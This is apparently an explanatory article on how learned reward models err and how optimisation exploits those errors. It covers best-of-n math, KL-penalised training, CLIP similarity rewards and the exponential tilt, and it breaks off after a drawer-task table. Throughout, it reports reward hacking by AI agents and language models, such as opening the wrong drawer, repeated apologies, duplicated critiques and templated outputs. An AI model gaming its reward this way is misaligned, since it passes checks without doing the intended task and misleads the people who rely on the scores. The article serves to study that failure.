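# Errors in learned reward models and how agents exploit them

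## Learned rewards and their errors

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour. Engineers build one when they want an AI system to do something that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer. They then train the system to earn high scores. The scores only approximate what people want, and a few behaviours that nobody wanted score very well. Training for a higher score can push the system towards those behaviours, such as a robot opening the wrong drawer or a chatbot apologising in reply after reply. Researchers most often call such failures reward hacking or overoptimisation.

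In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target. The thermostat's policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as turning the heater on below 70°F. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of its observations and actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a whole response usually counts as one action.

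A reward for an office-cleaning robot is harder to write than the thermostat's, which takes one line. The true reward is the score that would exactly express the intended goal, and designers usually cannot compute it during training. Training instead maximises a different score, called the proxy reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and can collect the full reward by closing its eyes.

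A reward model learns a proxy reward from data, so nobody has to write one by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the practical case for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. Instead, people judge a small sample (less than 1% of the agent's interactions in their experiments), and a network learns to predict those judgments and scores the rest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

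### Three ways to learn a reward

The standard method for language models starts from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal response or giving a consistent mark out of ten. The reward model then has to turn a pile of such choices into a score for each response. It does so with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

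P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

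Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of a Bradley–Terry score, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every response's score leaves the fit exactly as good, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to other scores.

Christiano and colleagues used the method on video clips one to two seconds long, adding up the predicted reward over each clip. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. Bradley–Terry models remain in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes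 one trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counselling replies and another trained on readers' preferences between stories.

A classifier can be trained without pairs, because each training example has its own label, success or failure. The network learns to output the probability of success. Lambert describes this design for mathematics problems, where a checker can label each solution by its final answer. In robotics, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward model named Robometer, which takes eight frames from a video of the robot and a written instruction, and returns a success probability. Robometer also predicts progress, so an attempt can earn partial credit before the task is complete.

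Researchers can also compute a reward without task-specific training. A pretrained network turns the video and the instruction into vectors, called embeddings, and the reward is their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n. As *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it for language models, the method draws n responses from the existing policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, so only n controls how strongly the method optimizes the reward.

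Policy-gradient training samples behaviours, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that behaviours with above-average reward become more probable. It then samples again from the updated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, limits how far each update can move the policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

For that reason developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximises

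E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward of the policy π, and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs of π, of the logarithm of how much more probable π makes them than π₀ did. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain response 1% of the time and the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. With β at 0.1 that move costs 0.46 points of reward, so it pays only if the average score rises by more than that. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home, and the objective has an exact solution for every β.

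Liu and colleagues explain the KL penalty as a precaution against a noisy or misspecified reward model, since a policy that drifts far may exploit the model's weaknesses instead of improving. The KL term depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it penalizes an improvement as much as an exploit that moves them equally far.

### Where the errors come from

The approximation error for a behaviour is its proxy reward minus its true reward, so a positive error means that the reward model overrates the behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the other way round and call the result the proxy gap. When the true reward is either success or failure, a false positive rewards a behaviour that did not fulfil the task, and a false negative withholds reward from one that did. Errors can do damage only when they differ between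 competing behaviours, because adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the winner of best-of-n nor the optimum of the penalised objective.

Part of the error comes from having too little data. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for this kind of training, was trained on about 33,000 prompts. That much data takes a lot of human work to produce, but it covers only a tiny part of what people might ask or a model might answer, and the reward model has to extrapolate its scores for the rest.

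Reward models also make errors because their capacity is limited. Liu and colleagues describe a typical reward model as a language model whose final layer is replaced by a small head that converts the internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this representation has 4,096 dimensions. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score, however much they differ in quality. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive identical scores. Extra labels help only if training changes the representation, which in practice it does, up to a point. Robot reward models have a cruder limit of the same kind. Robometer sees only eight frames, so anything that happens between them or outside the camera's view cannot affect its score.

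Reward models can also learn to reward features that merely correlate with better responses. A comparison records which response somebody preferred, but not why. If polite responses also tend to be the better ones in the training data, a network can improve its fit by rewarding politeness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until the training run collapsed. Rewarding apologies may have reduced the reward model's accuracy very little on ordinary responses, which makes this kind of error hard to spot in advance.

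The labels contain mistakes because people misread, get tired and disagree with one another. The plain Bradley–Terry formula predicts that almost nobody will choose the worse option when the gap in score is large, but real raters make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, so even the most obvious comparison would come out wrong 5% of the time. Some noise also depends on the task. Their agent never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert when it learned from real people, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

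The last source of error is behaviour unlike the training data. A reward model learns from behaviours that some policy produced at the time of labelling. As optimisation improves the policy, it produces other behaviours, for which the reward model has seen few or no labels. This error therefore grows during optimisation, while the others stay the same.

In 2016, before anyone had trained a large language model with a learned reward, Amodei and colleagues noted that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to exploitation if it is pathologically high along even one dimension. They linked the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit flaws in a network. Researchers had already been learning rewards from preferences for several years, but much of the early work used small problems and hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the method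 up to deep networks. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training and did not update the reward model afterward, it captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed a reward function trained in advance and then frozen as a possible defence for cases where an agent can influence its own reward. The Pong result counts slightly against that proposal. They had warned that freezing the reward function might create other vulnerabilities, and the Pong agent exploited one. Christiano and Amodei, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, and their colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

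### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can have a low average error on typical behaviour and still be unreliable, as a small example shows.

Suppose a policy can produce 100,000 behaviours, all equally likely, and the reward model scores 99,990 of them correctly. The other ten are complete failures with a true reward of 0, but the model scores them 1, slightly higher than it scores any real success. The model is 99.99% accurate, and a randomly drawn behaviour has a 0.01% chance of being one of those ten, which few people would worry about.

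Best-of-n, by contrast, returns a failure whenever at least one of the n draws is a failure, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 1% for best-of-100 and about 63% for best-of-10,000. Only the amount of searching differs between the two cases; the reward model and its average error are the same. An ordinary test would give little warning, because a random sample of 1,000 behaviours has a 90% chance of containing none of the ten failures, and the model would then get a perfect score.

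A trained policy can do worse than best-of-n because it could produce the ten failures every time, which would put it about 9.2 nats from its starting point. Whether the KL penalty prevents this depends on β and the rewards for the alternatives.

Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this point by bounding how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. The bound depends on ε², the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's own responses. One term in the bound shrinks as n grows, because more draws make a good response more likely. The other term, √(n·ε²), grows without limit. In the example, ε² is 0.0001, so this term is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1, the whole range of the reward, for 10,000.

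At 100 draws, the bound overstates this model's average loss, which is at most 0.01. A model that overrates one behaviour in 100 by 0.1 has the same average squared error (ε² = 0.0001), but best-of-100 draws at least one of those behaviours 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that in suitably bad cases the loss can grow at the rate of the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. ε² alone is not enough to identify those cases.

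Real reward models seldom divide so neatly into perfect scores and blunders. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats a smoother case, in which the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a bell curve. Let the correct answers score higher on average while the incorrect ones are more spread out. Taking the best of a few draws then helps, because the average dominates. With enough draws the wider spread wins, and the top score belongs to a wrong answer. The crossover comes at roughly

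n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. If the means are one point apart and the spreads differ by 0.3, n* is about 260. The formula is an approximation for where the wrong answers catch up, and best-of-n may peak somewhat earlier or later.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked where on the reward scale a proxy's accuracy matters most when training uses a KL penalty. With a proxy that ranked most responses correctly but reversed the order of the very best ones, the trained policy looked acceptable near its starting point, then collapsed as the KL divergence grew. With a proxy that ordered only the top 10% correctly and misgraded everything below, the policy came close to the best attainable result at moderate KL. These results are calculated under simplifying assumptions,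 including the generous one that equally good responses always get equal scores, which rules out the apology problem. Still, they agree with the best-of-n results that accuracy matters most among the highest-scoring behaviours.

The robot experiments of Luo and colleagues show how an average can mislead. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer's AUROC, the probability that it scored a random success above a random failure, was .850, where .5 is chance. In most failures the robot achieved little, and Robometer easily distinguished these from successes. In others the robot opened the wrong drawer, and between these and real successes the AUROC was only .539. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about a sixth of all failures, so they lowered the overall AUROC only slightly. The published rates imply that it was about .91 on the remaining failures. When Luo and colleagues trained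 policies against Robometer, wrong-drawer attempts became more common.

Benchmarks for reward models have the same problem. A model's score on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward-model accuracy across many subjects, strongly indicates how well it will do in best-of-n sampling. For full reinforcement learning, the paper describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on details of the training set-up that a general benchmark cannot capture.

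Conversely, a reward model can have a high average error and do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in policy-gradient training, errors can be benign when they fall on outputs with a low proxy reward or a low probability under the starting policy. For best-of-n, suppose a reward model scrambles the scores of the worst 50,000 of the 100,000 behaviours but keeps them all below the scores of the better half. It is then wrong about nearly half of the behaviours, but these errors can affect the choice in best-of-100 only if all 100 draws come from the bottom half, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰.

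## How a similarity score rewards the wrong behaviour

The best-known source of similarity rewards is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with text, not to judge behaviour. CLIP turns any picture and any sentence into comparable vectors, so an engineer can type "a humanoid robot kneeling", compare that sentence with each camera frame, and reward the robot for a good match. This works for some tasks, but for others it rewards behaviour that merely resembles what the sentence describes.

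### From captions to rewards

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose output vectors have the same number of dimensions. At first the two kinds of vector have nothing to do with each other. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of N pictures with their captions.
2. Encode all of them and scale every vector to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two vectors is simply their dot product.
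3. Compute the similarity of every picture to every caption, which gives N² numbers.
4. Adjust both encoders so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other N − 1. Do the same for each caption and the N pictures.

For picture i, training reduces the loss

−log [ exp(wᵢ·uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(wᵢ·uⱼ/T) ]

where wᵢ is the picture's vector, the uⱼ are the vectors of the N captions, and T is a setting called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. With T at 0.01, a caption that leads a rival by only 0.05 in cosine similarity comes out about 150 times as probable. Small differences in similarity are therefore enough, and training has little reason to enlarge them once they pick out the right caption.

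To get a reward, the engineer freezes both encoders, encodes the instruction once, and scores each state s of the environment by

r(s) = f_I(s)·f_T(instruction) / (‖f_I(s)‖ ‖f_T(instruction)‖)

where f_I(s) is the vector for an image of s, and f_T is the text encoder. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that the goal can also be a picture. Since the instruction stays fixed, the reward depends only on how closely the image vector lines up with one direction.

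### What the training never had to separate

The loss compares a caption only with the other captions in its batch, and most of those describe different scenes. If the others describe a wedding, a bus and a plate of pasta, the model can match a photo of a dog on a beach to its caption just by detecting the dog. Whether the dog is to the left of a ball, or has just dropped it, matters only if another caption in the batch differs in exactly that respect, which rarely happens by chance.

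In control tasks, success and failure often differ only in details such as how objects are arranged, because the room, the objects and the camera usually stay the same. *ReCLIP* (2022) tested CLIP on spatial arrangement, using synthetic images of simple objects. In one version of the test, CLIP had to match a phrase to one of two images, only one of which showed the arrangement described. Its scores were largely unaffected by whether an object was to the left or right of another, or in front of or behind it.

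*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) names two faults that arise when similarity scores serve as rewards. The first, state entanglement, is that the score responds to shared words and appearances rather than to what the action changes in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share three of their four words, so their vectors may be close, although the two actions lead to very different states.

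Their other fault, composition insensitivity, concerns instructions with several parts. If the task is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, an agent that only picks up the tool may score well. The order of the steps may also have little effect on the score. An agent that does maintenance on a machine and then turns it off can score about as well as one that safely turns it off first, because both perform the same actions.

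To test for both faults, Huang and colleagues took pairs of matching behaviour and instruction from three games and altered either the behaviour or the instruction in each pair. The games were Crafter (a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft), the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a navigation task in the grid world Minigrid. In the table, A and B stand for two consecutive sub-tasks.

| Change to a matching pair | What the altered pair looks like | Does the behaviour still fulfil the instruction? |
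|---|---|---|
| Reverse the frames | A climb down a ladder becomes a climb up | No |
| Negate the instruction | The text now forbids what the agent does | No |
| Swap the order in one half | The agent does B then A; the text asks for A then B | No |
| Cut the behaviour short | The agent does A; the text asks for A then B | No |
| Cut the text short | The agent does A then B; the text asks for A | Arguably yes |
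| Rephrase the instruction | Different words, same meaning | Yes |

In all three games, the reward models gave high scores to altered pairs that fail the instruction. A high score for a shortened text is perhaps fair, since the agent did what the text asked and then something more, but a high score for a negated instruction is wrong because the agent did what the text told it not to do.

Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned these models on expert play, with about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid but only around 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They had included altered pairs of the same kind as negative examples, which should have taught the models the difference, but false positives remained. Replacing CLIP with X-CLIP, a version pretrained on video, did not help. In Crafter, 98% of the pairs that the CLIP-based models accepted were correct matches, compared with 21% for X-CLIP. The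 cartoonish graphics may have been too unlike the videos X-CLIP had learned from.

### Rewards in the wrong places

The way these systems give reward makes the problem worse. The agent works through a list of instructions, 97 of them for Montezuma's Revenge, and its reward at each step is the similarity between its recent behaviour and the current instruction. Once the rewards for an instruction add up to 2.0, the system moves on to the next one, whether or not the agent has carried out the current one. If a false positive gives the agent 0.25 per step, the agent can stay in that state for eight steps, collect the full 2.0 and move on to the next instruction.

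Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received rewards during training. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to grab a key and leave through a door. Agents received rewards across large parts of the room instead of at the goal states, even for falling off cliffs. One of the reward models scores only the latest frame, and one of the instructions is to climb down a ladder. A single frame of a figure in mid-air may look a lot like a frame of a figure climbing down, though the researchers don't trace the rewards to particular instructions.

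The other two games have no fixed camera view, so a map of the screen would mean little. Instead, Huang and colleagues measured how many steps separated each reward from the point where the agent reached the goal. Many rewards came too early, which makes them false positives. In Minigrid, the reward model also often gave no reward when the agent did reach the goal. Agents trained on these rewards did worse overall than agents driven by curiosity alone, even in Crafter, where the reward model's precision on test pairs was 0.98. Those test pairs resembled the expert play used for fine-tuning rather than the agents' own behaviour.

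### The geometry of the space

Huang and colleagues blame cosine similarity. Their tests can't quite establish this, because the encoders may have produced poor vectors, which would also lead to bad scores. The difference matters because better training data could fix an encoder, but not a limit built into the geometry of cosine similarity.

Some of the embedding geometry suits a similarity-based reward. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes how pictures of one kind of thing, such as dogs, form a compact cluster on the sphere of unit vectors, and the matching text scores higher with that cluster than with others. Where clusters are tight and well separated, a single threshold on cosine similarity can determine whether a new picture belongs to one, which is what a reward for "a dog is in view" needs.

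Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no embedding space like CLIP's can represent basic content correctly and also represent even one of the following: which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation. Their argument starts from a picture of two objects. The picture's vector should be similar to the vectors for those two objects and dissimilar to the vectors for all other objects. The best choice is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. Roughly speaking, if colours enter the sum in the same way, then "red cube and blue ball" and "blue cube and red ball" end up at the same point, because both add up red, blue, cube and ball without recording which colour went with which object.

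Negation creates a different conflict. The natural place for "not a dog" is directly opposite "dog", and for "not a cat" directly opposite "cat". This makes the two negations exactly as similar to each other as "dog" is to "cat". But they should be much more similar than that, because nearly every picture fits both.

A real encoder can keep the two coloured scenes slightly apart, so the result is weaker than "impossible" suggests. The condition for basic content requires only that the right objects score higher than the wrong ones, and many positions near the sum satisfy it. The scenes coincide only at the single best position, which is the one the proof picks. The argument is better read as an explanation of why such differences are small, and a change in lighting or camera angle can easily outweigh a small difference. Kang and colleagues also trained a small network on the similarities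 between every word and every patch of the image, and it did better on a range of benchmarks. This suggests that the patches still contain much of the missing information, which is lost when the encoder compresses the whole image into one vector.

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also occupy completely separate regions of the space they are meant to share, each a narrow cone, according to *Mind the Gap* (2022). The paper traces this modality gap to the start of training. An untrained encoder squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the distance between them. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed such causes in a simulation and still found the gap, which points to the contrastive loss itself. As of July 2026 the question was open, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive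 loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) notes that a mechanistic understanding is still lacking.

For a single instruction, the gap does little harm. It lowers the score of every picture by about the same amount, which doesn't change which behaviour scores highest as long as all episodes have the same length. But the amount depends on the instruction, so it is awkward to use one success threshold for all of them. A similarity of 0.3 may mean success for one instruction and failure for another.

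Closing the gap is not a safe repair either. The simplest method takes the vector g from the average text to the average image, and moves every image vector x back by λg and every text vector t forward by λg. At λ = 0.5 the two averages coincide. The score becomes

(x − λg)·(t + λg) = x·t + λ(x·g) − λ(g·t) − λ²‖g‖²

In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects CLIP's choice of label for a picture. The term −λ(g·t) differs between labels, so it favours some of them whatever the picture shows. On ten image datasets, CLIP did predict the favoured labels more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Accuracy improved under mild correction and fell under strong correction.

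A reward model scores many pictures against one text, so the term to worry about is λ(x·g). It gives a bonus to any picture that lies far along the gap direction, regardless of the instruction, although rescaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards complicates the algebra. Sato and colleagues did not test rewards. In their comparison, methods that close the gap through further training kept or improved accuracy, so the danger seems to lie in the crude shift rather than in a small gap as such.

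High-dimensional spaces also tend to contain hubs, which are points that count among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *NeighborRetr* (2025) found that 937 items in CLIP's search results appeared in fewer than four neighbour lists, while others appeared in more than sixteen. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) shows how high a hub can score in ImageBind, a model that puts several kinds of data in one space. The centre of all text queries has an average similarity of 0.454 to the individual queries, and an image constructed to lie near that centre averaged 0.392. Ordinary images had a lower average similarity to their own correct captions.

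An agent that could bring about such an image would score well on almost any instruction, but it is unknown whether agents can do this. The attacker who made the image in that experiment could alter pixels freely, whereas an agent can reach only frames that its environment can produce.

### Where similarity rewards worked

The most encouraging results come from *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, in which Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with no reward except its similarity to one sentence. For each of eight tasks, they took the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and one author watched 100 episodes. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

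| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The five perfect scores are evidence against the idea that similarity rewards always lead agents to the wrong behaviour. The researchers selected each agent for its high proxy reward, which is where exploitation should show up, and a person still judged every episode a success. But the tasks suited the method, because each is a static pose that a single frame can show. None requires steps in a particular order or a choice between similar objects.

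The robot may have failed to stand on one leg because its round feet make the pose physically impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips both look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspected that CLIP could not detect such small differences in posture. If so, the failures on these two poses are mild cases of state entanglement.

The success also depended on conditions that the instruction doesn't mention. With the simulator's original graphics, the robot learned to kneel in only 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Model size mattered even more. Of four CLIP models, the three smaller ones never produced successful kneeling, and the largest produced it in 100% of episodes. The agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with size, so it didn't show at what size the reward would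 become good enough to learn from.

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a correction called goal-baseline regularisation. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let b be the vector for that sentence, g the vector for "a humanoid robot kneeling" and s the vector for the current image, all of length 1. The line L through b and g represents the change from just being a robot to being a kneeling one. The reward is

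R(s) = 1 − ½‖a·proj_L(s) + (1 − a)·s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L nearest to s, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. At a = 1 only the position along the line counts. A change in the background that moves s at right angles to the line then has no effect on the reward.

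When a is 1, any image whose vector projects onto g gets the full reward, even if it otherwise has little to do with a kneeling robot. Rocamonde and colleagues couldn't be sure that the line captures everything relevant, so they tuned a, and most intermediate values did better than either extreme. On the kneeling task, the correction brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for small models. The success rates in the table come from agents trained without it.

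*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja et al., 2023) used CLIP to reward agents that had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, or open apps on an emulated Android phone. The system compared the current image with a list of possible goals and converted the similarities to probabilities, as CLIP's training loss does with captions, rather than using the raw similarity as the reward. If the probability of the assigned goal passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Otherwise, it received 0.

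This design prevents some kinds of exploitation. An image gains nothing from being equally close to all the goals, because the common part cancels when the similarities become probabilities. An agent also can't accumulate small rewards for near misses. But this protection covers only the goals on the list. If "lift the blue cup" isn't among them, the reward for "lift the red cup" can be just as high when the agent lifts the blue one.

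Baumli and colleagues tracked the true reward throughout training, without showing it to the agent. It rose along with the CLIP reward. A gap between the two persisted, but the researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", meaning that the true reward never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. A longer run might have ended differently. They also found that larger models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

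These results don't really contradict those of Huang and colleagues. The humanoid had to hold a pose and the household agent had to reach one of a known set of goals, while Montezuma's Revenge requires a long sequence of precisely timed moves in graphics that look nothing like photographs. Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the limitations they saw, but they left to future work whether the rewards remain reliable under optimisation.

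### Similarity rewards since 2025

Much of the newer work on robot rewards uses models trained on video, such as Robometer, but researchers still build on CLIP. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score a frame by

0.7 × (similarity to the goal text) − 0.3 × (similarity to the first frame of the episode)

The second term is meant to reward the robot for moving away from where it started. To test the score, the researchers took frames from six successful episodes at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion and checked whether the score rose from each frame to the next. It rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but it rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. Tasks with small objects gave the weakest signals. In one, the robot has to insert a peg that is about seven pixels long in the image CLIP receives.

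All these frames came from successful episodes, so the test couldn't show whether failures also score well. They might, because the second term raises the score whenever the scene looks less like the first frame. Suppose a robot knocks over a shelf, and the similarity to the first frame falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The score rises by 0.06, as much as if the similarity to the goal text had risen by almost 0.09, which is a large change for CLIP. The paper reports no search for this kind of exploitation. It does report better success rates on a task where a four-legged robot walks to a target, which rules out gross exploitation there, but in that experiment the CLIP score only supplemented a hand-written reward.

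Zhang and colleagues also tried having a language model caption each frame and comparing the caption with the goal. When they phrased the goal as an action, such as opening a drawer by pulling the handle, the captions tended to echo the goal before the robot had done anything, which raised the similarity score. Describing the finished state worked better. Baumli and colleagues had seen something similar with Android apps, where a prompt describing the resulting screenshot made a better reward than a command to open the app.

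Similarity rewards are also used to train language models, by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to match a stronger model's answers on five short tasks. The paper identifies a risk that generic or templated answers will score well. But for the trained model it reports only the reward, the randomness of the outputs and the size of the policy updates, so it has no independent measure of the answers' quality.

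When the model had to copy a text exactly, the average reward levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8. A perfect copy would have a similarity of 1, so many of the copies can't have been exact. When the model had to turn a positive sentence into a negative one, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the randomness of the outputs fell to almost nothing. Plashchinsky reads this as the model finding a family of rewrites that score well and exploiting it for the rest of training. The reward curve would look the same whether those rewrites were acceptable or just a stock phrase.

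In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for Tibetan translations and headlines whose embeddings were close to those of reference texts. Because the embedding model handles several languages, a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese could in principle score as well as a proper translation. They call such output reward hacking and added a rule that checks which script the text is in.

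With the rule in place, average similarity on translation reached 0.72. A run without the rule, but with an added reward for word overlap, ended at 0.23, and its outputs often mixed the two languages. That low score fits poorly with reward hacking, because a policy that had learned to exploit the similarity score should have a high one. The word-overlap reward may have been responsible, and the researchers report no run with the similarity reward alone.

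Their independent checks are more informative. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 0.40 to 0.45 during reinforcement learning, so the gain in similarity was real. A separate language model compared the outputs with those of a model given ordinary supervised training on the same data. It chose the similarity-trained model's headlines over the supervised model's by 51% to 35%, but chose the supervised model's translations by 59% to 34%.

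The clearest case of exploitation in text comes from a reward that uses a language model, rather than cosine similarity, to judge resemblance. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques of answers and earned a reward when they resembled human critiques. At first the reward measured how many of the human points the model had covered. The model learned to produce too many critiques, which raised the reward but lowered its benchmark results. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised superfluous points. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The researchers then told the judging model to check for repetition first.

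## Which behaviours an optimiser amplifies

A reward model can overrate many behaviours, but training makes only some of them more common. When training uses a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best possible policy using only the starting policy, the proxy reward and the size of the penalty. An engineer can therefore estimate before training which overrated behaviours will become more common.

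### The exponential tilt

For a starting policy π₀, the policy that maximises the penalised objective E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where τ is one behaviour, such as a robot's whole trajectory, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(τ) = β·log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β·log Z

Putting this into the objective, for any policy π at all, gives

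E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when π equals π*.

Researchers call this optimum an exponential tilt of the starting policy. If behaviour A scores d higher than behaviour B, the tilt multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(d/β), so 1/β measures the strength of the optimisation. A lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when 1/β = 2 and by about 22,000 when 1/β = 20.

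The formula does not include the true reward, so two behaviours with the same proxy reward keep their original relative odds, even if one succeeds and the other fails. A behaviour that the starting policy never produces still has zero probability under the formula, though in real training, changing a network's parameters can create new behaviour.

### When a kind of failure grows

Engineers usually care about kinds of behaviour, such as all the ways of opening the wrong drawer, rather than single trajectories. Let p₀(c) be the share of class c under the starting policy. After the tilt its share is

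p(c) = p₀(c)·M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the class, M is the same average over everything, and both averages use the starting policy. Differentiating the logarithm of the share with respect to 1/β gives the growth rate:

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = (mean reward of class c) − (mean reward of all behaviours)

Both means are those of the tilted policy at that strength. Under very weak optimisation, they are the means of the starting policy, which engineers can measure. A class of behaviour then becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores above the average, which is low for a mediocre starting policy.

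In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, for example, the starting policy opened the requested drawer in 17.2% of attempts, with a mean Robometer score of .64, and the wrong drawer in 14.1%, with a mean of .61. The remaining 68.7% mostly achieved little, and their mean must have been about .18, because the mean over all attempts was .32. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both scored far above the overall mean, so optimisation should make both more common.

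To put numbers on this, pretend that every attempt in a class gets exactly the class's mean score, and set 1/β to 2:

| Class | Starting share | exp(2 × score) | Product | Share after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer opened | .172 | 3.60 | .619 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened | .141 | 3.39 | .478 | 23% |
| Other failures | .687 | 1.43 | .985 | 47% |

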